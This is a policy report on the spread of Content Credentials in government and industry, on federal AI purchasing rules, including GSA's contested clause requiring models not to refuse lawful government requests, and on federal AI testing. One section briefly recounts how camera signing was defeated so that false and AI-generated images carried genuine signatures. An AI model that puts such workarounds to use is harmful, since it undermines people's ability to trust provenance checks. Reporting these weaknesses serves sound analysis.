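
### Federal guidance and federal practice

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to study how to authenticate and label digital content and then write guidance. OMB was then to instruct agencies on labelling and authenticating the content they publish, to strengthen public confidence in it. The order also asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changing them to match. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, published its survey of the technical methods in November 2024. President Trump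 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before OMB's instructions were due, and no government-wide replacement seems to have followed.

The same month, the NSA published its non-binding advice jointly with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and Britain. It recommends that organisations stop stripping metadata from their files, including files they exchange with suppliers, and keep originals in read-only storage so that they can later match a stripped copy to its original. It also suggests uses beyond news photography, such as crime scene pictures, satellite images and scientific figures.

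The Defense Department has gone further, though only for its public affairs work. Its *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction that took effect that July, requires staff to disclose when they have used generative AI to create or edit a picture and to label photorealistic results as illustrations. It only recommends durable credentials, which "should" go on the department's visual information, whether or not AI was involved, "to the extent possible" and "as a good practice". The instruction sets no date for this and does not require anyone to count the signed pictures, whereas OMB's HTTPS order had both a deadline and a public dashboard.

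According to C2PA, the Defense Department already displays credentials on DVIDS, its website for photographs and video, so that visitors can click on a picture and see its history. C2PA does not say how many of the pictures have them. The American embassy in Guinea has a smaller and more complete scheme. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks*, embassy leaders acted after fake videos of the French ambassador and Guinean politicians circulated, along with a false claim that American forces were training Guinean troops to attack civilians. The embassy now puts credentials and invisible watermarks on all the images of its officers that it shares on social media, and offers an online tool where anyone can upload an image to check it.

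The project was under way by May 2025, when Digimarc announced it in *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025). Digimarc supplies the watermarks, and Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative to promote the standard, so both have reason to describe the scheme favourably. Neither gives evidence of how many Guineans have used the tool or whether it has stopped a rumour.

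Congress has mostly proposed federal use of content provenance rather than required it. The U.S. Senate's *Digital Defense Content Provenance Act of 2023* (2023) proposed a Defense Department pilot and a course at the school that trains the department's public affairs staff. BillTrack50's *US S3563* (2025) summarises a later bill that would require the department to produce, by 1 June 2026, a plan for using open provenance standards in its public media. That bill was still in committee in June 2026.

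Libraries and archives have a different problem, because they have to document material that other people made, some of it with AI. On 26 August 2026, the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), whose contributors include the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian Institution, published draft recommendations for them for public comment. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026) sets out four levels, in which an institution plans what provenance information it needs, defines who will collect it, requires standard formats, and tests whether the system works. Even the highest level does not require signatures or outside verification. Besides C2PA, the draft mentions JPEG Trust, a standard for pictures that builds on C2PA's specification, and PREMIS, a scheme for recording how an archive has looked after a file, which some institutions may be able to extend.

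Britain began a trial of Content Credentials in October 2026. Government Communications, the Cabinet Office's communications service, says in its notice *Content Credentials* that it will test them on some of its digital content over a few weeks, and directs the public to a free Adobe tool for checking them. France Télévisions, a public broadcaster, signs its daily news programme. These efforts are small compared with an order that covers every agency, and the two American schemes in regular use began without such an order.

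### Who uses credentials outside government

Private use has grown quickly from a low base, and most of the growth has been in signing. C2PA had over 200 members in January 2025, according to the NSA, and more than 400 by July 2026, according to IPTC. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to the content their AI tools generate. Google's Pixel phones support them, and Samsung adds them to pictures edited with AI on its Galaxy S25.

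Leica was early among camera makers to adopt Content Credentials, with a model in October 2023. Canon sells a system for two of its cameras specifically to news organisations. Sony began with news organisations and now sells a version of its *Camera Authenticity Solution* to individual photographers, which covers only still images as of December 2026. The system also checks that the camera was pointing at a real, three-dimensional subject, since a photographer could otherwise get a genuine signature by photographing a fake on a screen.

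Fewer companies show credentials to the public. Besides LinkedIn's pin, TikTok uses credentials to label videos as AI-generated, and YouTube has a "captured with a camera" label. Most people never see any of this. IPTC notes that browsers do not display credentials by default, so a reader has to install an extension or upload the file to a checking site. DNSSEC has a similar gap between domain owners who sign and resolvers that check. But an internet provider can turn on DNSSEC checking for its customers without their needing to notice, whereas a content credential is useful only if a person reads it or a platform acts on it.

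Since June 2025, C2PA has run a conformance programme that assesses whether products that create or check credentials follow the specification and meet security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and over 120 more companies had expressed interest. Applicants have to queue. Products outside the programme can still claim to follow the standard, but other tools may not accept their signatures. C2PA advises buyers to ask the suppliers of these products for a demonstration in the buyer's own workflow.

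### Genuine signatures on false pictures

In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation is more damaging for photographs than for websites, because a website can install a new certificate the same day but an existing photograph cannot be signed again at the moment of capture.

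A more heavily tested product has also failed since the Nikon episode, which might have been an early product's mistake. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows an AI-generated image that a public checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the conformance programme's highest security rating. Buchanan argues that governments and well-funded companies could do the same, and that they are the forgers signatures most need to stop.

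This criticism is strongest against claims that a camera took a picture. Millions of people own phones, and an attacker who controls one can misuse its key. An agency's own key is easier to protect, because a few trained people can keep it on a guarded server. A signature that means "the Army published this" is therefore more reliable than one that means "a phone camera took this", even though the software behind them is much the same.

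### Privacy

The provenance data that helps honest publishers could also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later wants to send a news organisation footage of corporate wrongdoing without revealing who she is. The provenance data could identify her even though she has never used AI.

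IPTC replies that nobody has to enter identifying information, and that the specification lets people redact details such as the location and time of capture. But it concedes that few tools have implemented redaction well, so for now it tells publishers to strip all existing data before publication and add a new record containing only what they are willing to vouch for. Paul Reinitz, a consultant IPTC quotes, recommends a similar arrangement in which a source proves their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the picture publicly.

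This protects the source from the public once the file reaches a careful newsroom, but not if somebody intercepts the file on the way or the source sends it to an organisation that publishes it unaltered. It also removes the evidence that a camera took the picture, so readers have to rely on the publisher's reputation. Reinitz accepts that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. The example of the documentary maker's distributors also weakens the reply that credentials are voluntary, because a tool that is optional under the specification may be compulsory in practice.

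Masnick also objects to labels that show only that somebody used AI, because they put a person who used it to write in a second language, or because of a disability, in the same category as a person making a deepfake. C2PA's records can be more precise, since they distinguish generated content from minor and major edits, but a platform may still reduce them to one word. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI and took part in drafting the European code of practice, so its complaint is about how companies carry out the rules.

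### Laws that bind companies directly

Three governments now require companies to mark the provenance of content, without waiting for industry to copy official practice. China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate content with AI must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI. The rules use their own mandatory technical standard, not C2PA.

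The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties began on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, which postponed other duties by more than a year, gave generators already on the market only until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. The Act does not name a technology, but IPTC reports that the accompanying code of practice recommends using signed metadata and watermarks together. According to Masnick, the rules led the AI company Anthropic to watermark the text its models write.

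California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, goes beyond AI companies. An amendment of October 2025 moved its starting date from January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to platforms and cameras:

| Who | From | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI image, video and audio generators with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden disclosure in the output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for detecting the company's own content |
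| Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | Detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | New devices from 1 January 2028 | Offer users a hidden disclosure in what they capture, switched on by default |

The duty on platforms covers the step where the Army's photograph lost its provenance record. The duty on device makers could do the most to get credentials onto genuine pictures, but it also extends the privacy problem to people who never chose to sign anything. Both duties apply in one state, but its market is large enough that companies may prefer to make the changes everywhere.

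American agencies' use of credentials probably did little to produce these laws. The EU and California passed theirs in 2024 and China adopted its rules in March 2025, all before the Defense Department wrote its instruction. California extended its law to platforms and cameras three months after the instruction. According to the NSA's January 2025 list, OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe were already signing AI-generated images by then, more than a year before any European or Californian duty took effect.

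### Closer to HTTPS or to DNSSEC?

The conditions that separated the earlier cases suggest mixed prospects for Content Credentials. A lone adopter gains little from the general public, because few people look at credentials. The most careful readers can instead check over HTTPS whether the photograph is on the agency's own website. IPTC cites a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway which found that provenance labels increased trust in news platforms, but a publisher gets that benefit only where readers see the label.

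Some organisations benefit from Content Credentials even if no one else adopts them. A news agency, for example, can give its photographers cameras that sign their pictures, then check the signatures when the pictures arrive. This probably explains why Canon and Sony started with news organisations. Companies that train AI models also have a reason to adopt the standard, because models degrade if they learn from too much AI-generated material, and credentials can help filter it out.

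The work and expense of adopting Content Credentials vary even more than they did for HTTPS. Users of AI image generators or supported phones have little or nothing to do. A newsroom has to connect a signing service to its publishing system, which IPTC says is most of the expense, and pay from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year for an identity certificate. Nobody yet offers publishers free, automated certificates as Let's Encrypt does for websites.

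Some platforms act as gatekeepers for Content Credentials, but they do not all encourage people to keep them. Chrome's warnings penalized sites that had not adopted HTTPS. TikTok labels videos whose credentials show that AI made them, so a creator who dislikes the label can remove the credentials and may avoid it. YouTube's camera label instead rewards people who keep their credentials. Rules against stripping credentials, and watermarks that survive stripping, matter more for AI-generated content than for official photographs, whose publishers want people to find the credentials.

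Federal purchasing seems to have little power to spread Content Credentials. Agencies buy the same phones and editing software as everyone else, so a requirement could spread, but Google, Samsung and Adobe already support the standard. A purchasing rule could do more for the systems that publish and deliver pictures, where credentials often disappear. Drupal, a publishing system behind about 1.7 million websites, can already read and display credentials. An agency could require the same of its other suppliers, and require them to keep credentials by default when they resize a picture.

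At the end of 2026, Content Credentials are closer to DNSSEC than to HTTPS. People sign far more content than they check, and intermediaries can accidentally break the provenance chain. But a handful of phone makers and platforms can change that for most people, as browser makers did for HTTPS, whereas DNSSEC depends on millions of owners signing their .com domains. New laws and the companies' own plans will probably make signing common for AI-generated content and new phone pictures by 2028. It is harder to predict whether readers will pay attention to the credentials.

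### What federal signing could add

DMARC may be the best model for official media because it can protect an agency's name even if no other domain uses it. Similarly, if an agency signed every photograph it published, a missing signature would be a reason to question a picture attributed to it, even if no one else signed theirs. A reporter who received a supposed Army photograph could look for its record or watermark and call the Army if there was none. The embassy in Guinea can offer this check because it marks all images of its officers. The Defense Department cannot while it signs only "to the extent possible", because a genuine photograph may be unsigned.

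If an agency signs everything it publishes, a mistake with credentials could make a genuine official photograph appear altered during an emergency. NASA learned about this kind of risk with DNSSEC. An agency would need to test its signatures continually, as NIST did with its scans of federal domains.

Those tests could be government's most useful contribution to everyone else. Agencies publish large numbers of pictures through many systems, and nobody has published figures on how often credentials survive publication. An agency could sign a set of photographs, post them on the main platforms, download them and report which platforms kept the record, which watermarks still worked and how often fingerprints matched the wrong picture. Researchers could then adapt the test for other publishers' pictures, as they adapted the federal HTTPS scanner, pshtt. Official media would also give developers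 a public collection of files with a known history for testing their checking tools.

Agencies cannot make phones sign pictures by default or make social networks show where pictures came from. In August 2026 Apple had no provenance system of its own, though Buchanan noted rumours that it was developing one. Apple's choice of format will affect more photographs than any federal instruction. California's ban on platforms knowingly stripping provenance data takes effect on 1 January 2027. An agency could find out whether the ban had worked by running the posting test before that date and again a few months later.

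## AI risk rules in federal purchasing

Purchasing looks like a promising way for the government to spread AI standards, because agencies buy models from the same companies as everyone else. But these standards are vaguer than an internet protocol, and they don't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. Some are process rules for how a company should look for and manage risks. Others are contract terms for what a supplier must disclose, allow or avoid.

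### The AI RMF and ISO 42001

In 2020 Congress told NIST to write a risk management framework for AI (the AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks claims for disability benefits. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the tool and who can stop a release. Under "map", it writes down what the tool is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests how often the tool ranks genuine claims too low, and whether this happens more to some groups than others. Under "manage", it decides which problems to fix, which to accept and what to watch for after launch. The company chooses the error rate it will tolerate and does not receive a certificate.

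Companies can be certified to ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It works like the security standard ISO 27001, except that the company assesses the risks and effects of its AI. The outside audit covers how the company manages AI, so two certified companies could accept very different risks in their products.

### OMB's changes of direction

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) set minimum practices for agencies' own uses of AI that affect the public's rights or safety. OMB recommended but did not require the AI RMF as a source of further measures. A second memorandum later that year covered purchasing. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for governance tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures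 people can follow.

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the first memorandum with M-25-21, as JD Supra reported, and the second with M-25-22. The new administration wanted faster adoption, but it kept much of the old approach to risk. Agencies still have special duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, housing, credit or safety. They must arrange human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, stop uses that do not comply and publish any waivers, according to the National Law Review.

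M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), affects suppliers more directly. Contracts must permanently bar them from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly agrees. Agencies should also favour American AI and avoid depending on a single vendor. But OMB exempted common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Those are the products that agencies and private companies are most likely to have in common.

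The third change concerned what models say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, directed agencies to write the principles into new LLM contracts, and into existing ones where practicable.

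Under M-26-04, agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also ask about training, hidden instructions, bias tests and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

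Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Much of the basic list is paperwork that large developers already publish. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a supplier has little reason to redesign a product around it.

### GSA's draft clause

GSA tried to turn these policies into standard contract language. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The clause's terms come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Fox Rothschild noted in *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones.

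Within 30 days of winning a contract, a supplier had to list every AI system it used to do the work and report whether anyone had configured each one to meet a foreign, state or commercial compliance framework. ISO 42001 might have counted as such a framework, so a supplier could have had to report good practice as if it were a possible defect.

Suppliers had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours, then send daily updates until they resolved it. GSA took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which is mainly about threats to data and systems, so a chatbot giving a veteran dangerous medical advice would probably not have counted as one. However, suppliers had seven days to report any change to the service that materially weakened its safety guardrails or made its output more biased.

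**American-made systems.** OMB had asked agencies to use American AI as much as possible. GSA went further and banned foreign systems and any component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. AI products contain a lot of open-source code from around the world, so few suppliers could have been sure they complied.

**Ownership and training.** The government would own everything its staff typed into a system, everything the system produced and any custom version. Suppliers would not be allowed to train models on this material. They would have to keep it logically separate from other customers' data, using access controls or encryption rather than separate machines, and delete it when the contract ended.

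GSA's AI clause would override a supplier's own terms of service wherever the two conflicted, even if, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out, the government had already agreed to those terms. The main contractor would also be responsible for whether the AI companies behind its product complied. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would be promising that its AI provider met every term, though its only agreement with that provider is a standard online contract it cannot negotiate.

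GSA's draft required suppliers to provide, on request, documents "consistent with" the AI RMF, such as system cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's abilities and risks. The draft did not mention the RMF anywhere else. GSA asked for existing commercial documents that looked like the product of a risk process, but did not require suppliers to carry out that process.

GSA officials said at a July listening session that they wanted to protect the public's data while helping agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Both aims are reasonable, and the ban on training serves the first well. But *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment on the draft from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the clause would undermine its own objectives and the president's wider AI policy. Morgan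 Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) called the requirements "government-unique". This suggests limited spillover, because suppliers tend to confine such requirements to a government product.

### Whether a supplier could refuse

The most contested term was the licence GSA wanted to use each system for "any lawful Government purpose", under which the system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts summarised the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden".

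That reading is mostly right, but GSA wrote that the draft term did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers restrict their models by training them to decline certain requests, running filters that block some inputs and outputs, and publishing a usage policy that customers must accept. A model trained to refuse help with a biological weapon could presumably have gone on refusing, but the supplier would have had to switch off a filter or waive its usage policy. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* raises the practical objection that safety mechanisms built in during training are hard to separate out or disable.

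The draft came a week after a public break between the government and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Defense Department used Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in either of those uses, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the same day. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a picture of someone's life from data the government can buy.

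The department said it did not want to do either thing, so the two limits would have barely constrained it. The disagreement was about who decides how the military may use the technology. A government has good reason not to let a supplier rule on military operations. But when legislators have passed few laws about a technology, its supplier can reasonably doubt that "lawful" is a sufficient limit.

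On 27 February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would label the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. Anthropic replied that the law did not extend that far, and sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law.

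Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the clause after this "very public breakup". GSA dated its draft February 2026, so it may have written some of the terms before the break. Either way, the clause would have given every agency buying AI through the Schedule the kind of access the Defense Department had demanded.

### The clause that took effect

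GSA delayed the clause and published a narrower version on 17 June, covering the handling of government data in LLMs rather than AI in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA pulled back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, to which it had attached the ban on refusals. The new version also protected trade secrets and gave suppliers notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract. It still places substantial obligations on contractors, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

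Suppliers still had objections. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not meet some of the obligations. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

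GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe the changes.

| Term | Draft of March 2026 | Clause in force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor sells to an agency or uses in its work for one | LLM products the government is buying, including AI-enabled document tools |
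| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow both unbiased AI principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, with documents about the principles on request |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Origin rules need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components, but do pass down to models that publish only their weights |
| Subcontractors | Main contractor answers for every AI provider's compliance | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor makes "best efforts" to vet them |
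| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of ending a contract over bias | Reasonable costs, with no cap | No more than 25 percent of the affected order |
| Conflict with commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

Suppliers must still report within seven days any change that materially weakens safety guardrails. They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in a November update. When GSA issued the clause, there were no dates for the formal rulemaking, which was to include another round of public comment.

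*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports mostly relieved reactions. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a stronger foundation for protecting government data, but warned that an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its politics. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried similarly about GSA's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", since people disagree about what that means.

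The final clause is much easier to comply with than the March draft, but it is also much less of an AI safety standard, because it mainly protects the government's data. AI companies commonly promise business customers that they will not train on their data, so GSA is following private buyers on that point.

### The software attestation

The closest precedent for such a clause concerned software security. In 2020 intruders got into federal agencies by tampering with an update from a supplier, SolarWinds. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's response, which began with the 2021 presidential order. Goodwin predicted that the order would bring changes for private customers too. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using certain products. Producers would use a common form designed by CISA to attest that they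 followed secure development practices, such as protecting the systems on which they build their code.

CISA did not finish the secure software attestation form until March 2024, and on 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from a single approach for every agency. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) confirms the withdrawal, calling the process "unproven and burdensome" and objecting that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form, or for a list of a product's software components.

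OMB was right that a supplier's signature proves little, as the 2019 audit of defence contractors showed. But OMB gave no evidence on whether the form had improved any software, and suppliers had been signing it for less than two years. The 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI lasted about 12 months, and its companion on purchasing lasted about six. By contrast, OMB left the DNSSEC order in place for the more than six years that federal agencies needed to sign 82 percent of their domains.

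### CSET's case for purchasing rules

In a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schoemaker made the fullest argument for using contracts to spread AI standards. The government cannot hold AI companies to account for voluntary commitments, Schoemaker notes, but it can hold them to a contract, whose effects may also reach commercial customers. Congress and industry leaders have pointed to cybersecurity as the model, according to the paper.

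Schoemaker says NIST would first have to revise the AI RMF or write a new document, because the current framework contains no mandatory requirements and no method of assessment. Under the proposal, the government would then sort AI systems by risk level, whereas OMB's 2024 minimum practices applied equally to a robotic arm that sorts goods on an assembly line and to the AI that guides a missile. Outside auditors would check suppliers of the riskier systems, officials would make the final decision, and contracts would require suppliers to report incidents.

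Schoemaker's own evidence shows how expensive it becomes to audit suppliers. The Defense Department proposed to have assessors check contractors' cybersecurity before they could win work. After complaints, it cut the number of contractors that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It estimated that an assessment and certificate would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for assessing itself, and neither figure included the security work. In July 2026 the department suspended the programme's next phase, due that November, and allowed contracts to rely on self-assessment. AI lacks the detailed controls and two decades of practice that cybersecurity had, so audits of AI suppliers would probably be harder to carry out and easier to criticise.

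The first half of the argument is stronger. A contract can bind a supplier when a voluntary promise cannot. Whether the supplier then changes what it sells to other customers depends on how much it needs the contract and whether it sells everyone the same product.

### What federal customers are worth

Schoemaker counted $3.3 billion in federal awards for AI capabilities in 2022, less than half a percent of all federal contracts. The money went to many kinds of suppliers, mostly before chatbots became a business. Contract ceilings and the companies' own revenue statements give a rough estimate for the leading developers.

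In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the department spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would equal 1.4 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic reported in February 2026. It would equal at most 1 percent of OpenAI's rate, which the company put above $20 billion at the end of 2025. Civilian agencies added almost nothing to revenue at first, because Anthropic and OpenAI offered them chat products for a dollar per agency for a year.

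These estimates leave out classified work and models that agencies use through cloud companies and contractors. The true share could be several times higher and still be far below the 27 percent that Nagle cites for governments' share of software firms' revenue. Companies that build systems for government can get a much larger share of their revenue from it. Palantir reported that American and foreign governments supplied 55 percent of its revenue in 2024.

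Anthropic's refusal is consistent with this calculation, since the contract it put at risk was worth around 1 percent of its revenue. Hegseth's announcement threatened much more of that revenue, because Anthropic's other customers include companies that also work for the military. The government has the most leverage over a developer through those customers, but this leverage is poorly suited to spreading a standard. Companies can keep their customers by meeting a standard, but a supply-chain label punishes a company without showing anyone how to make a model safer.

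### Separate government models

AI developers already sell government versions of their products. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Google offers Gemini for Government. Anthropic announced Claude Gov for national security customers in June 2025 and said these models refused less often when working with classified material. Since August 2025, FedRAMP has prioritized conversational AI for federal workers, which brings such products to agencies sooner. But FedRAMP examines how a service protects data rather than how its model behaves.

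GSA's clause does not require suppliers to train an entirely separate model for the government, which would be expensive. Suppliers can meet most of the clause by storing federal data separately, turning off its use in training, changing the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers, and attaching different contract terms. OMB's list of evidence of neutrality includes instructions that a customer can add to the standard ones. All of these changes can be limited to the government's account, so a bank that uses the same underlying model would see no difference.

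Requirements that change the underlying model would spread further. If an agency asked for better handling of uncertainty and the developer achieved it in training, every customer would probably benefit, because developers prefer to maintain one main model. The seven-day notice about weakened guardrails could spread too. To give notice, a supplier has to check whether each update has made its model less safe, and the result applies to all its customers. Only the government is currently entitled to these notices under the clause, but GSA could ask suppliers to publish them.

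### State laws, insurers and corporate buyers

State laws give private companies a reason to adopt the AI RMF and ISO 42001 apart from federal purchasing. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, offered a comparable defence to companies that followed the RMF or ISO 42001, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. These laws reward a company that adopts the framework on its own, which federal purchasing has not done. They rely on NIST to write standards, as did companies that adopted its optional Cybersecurity Framework, and would work equally well if no agency bought any AI.

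Insurers could reward adoption with lower premiums, much as registries in the Netherlands charged less for signed domains. An early move in the American market instead let insurers reduce cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company that loses this cover may look for a specialist policy, and a specialist insurer has reason to ask how the company manages AI risk.

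Corporate buyers have probably done more than federal purchasing so far to spread AI risk standards. Amazon's cloud business obtained ISO 42001 certification in 2024 and Anthropic did in January 2025, though no federal rule required it. Microsoft has begun to require the certificate from some of its own AI suppliers. A large buyer's requirement can have wider effects because its suppliers also sell to others. Customers can also spread the certificate by repeatedly asking for it, as they did with SOC 2 reports for cloud services. The certificate covers a supplier's management process, so a certified supplier can still sell a model that gives bad advice.

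Over the next few years, federal purchasing will probably spread AI risk management only a little. System cards and promises about data are already common among the large developers, and the AI RMF will spread mostly through state law and private contracts. Agencies might have more effect on smaller firms that sell AI tools mainly to government, since those firms have no risk process and cannot easily give up their government customers. But the current clause mostly requires them to protect data, report certain changes and violations, make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and supply documents on request. Those duties fall short of the risk process that the AI RMF describes.

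### Terms that weaken safeguards

Purchasing could also spread terms that make models less safe. The March draft would have directly made models less safe for federal users. Separate versions for government and commercial customers, which limit the spread of good practice, would also have limited the spread of these terms, because a supplier can switch off a filter for an agency and leave it on for a bank.

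Federal purchasing is more likely to affect the rest of the industry through competition. If the government drops a developer that insists on limits and signs with one that does not, other developers learn that they can lose contracts by insisting on limits. The direct loss is small for a large developer, but military work also brings influence and access to officials. Companies sometimes change a policy for all customers rather than write an exception for the government. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, while it was working with the Defense Department on cybersecurity. The change might have been a sensible correction to an overly broad rule, but it shows that a company's usage policy for the public can change as its government work grows.

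Government practice could also spread through training. Claude Gov refuses less in a setting where over-refusal is a real problem. For example, an analyst may have a legitimate need for a summary of an intercepted message about an attack. If a developer made the same change to its main model to save the cost of maintaining two, the public would get a more permissive model without the agency's security checks.

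Disclosure rules could discourage safeguards in a less visible way. Under M-26-04, an agency can ask whether a developer changed its model to comply with foreign regulation, and the March draft would have made suppliers report changes made for state or commercial frameworks too. Officials may want to know about censorship demanded by a foreign government, a fair concern with some Chinese models, but the same question covers a European requirement to assess a model for serious risks. A supplier that expects trouble over its answer has a reason to keep its safety work out of any named framework, or to do less of it.

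## Government testing of AI models

Each company that adopts a risk framework has to carry out the framework's advice itself, whereas test results are easier to share. If a government laboratory finds that a model will help someone make a nerve agent, the finding matters as much to a bank as to the Defense Department, provided both use the same model. One evaluation can serve every buyer, and a developer that has completed it for the government has already borne the cost.

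A government test can also help private customers who don't know about it. If evaluators report a weakness and the developer fixes it in the product it sells to everyone, all its customers benefit, without anyone issuing or asking for a certificate.

### The American testing centre

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted a place where people could ask "Has someone checked out this model?" He added that the government would not regulate models. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the abbreviation CAISI is still in use. The renaming is part of President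 Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

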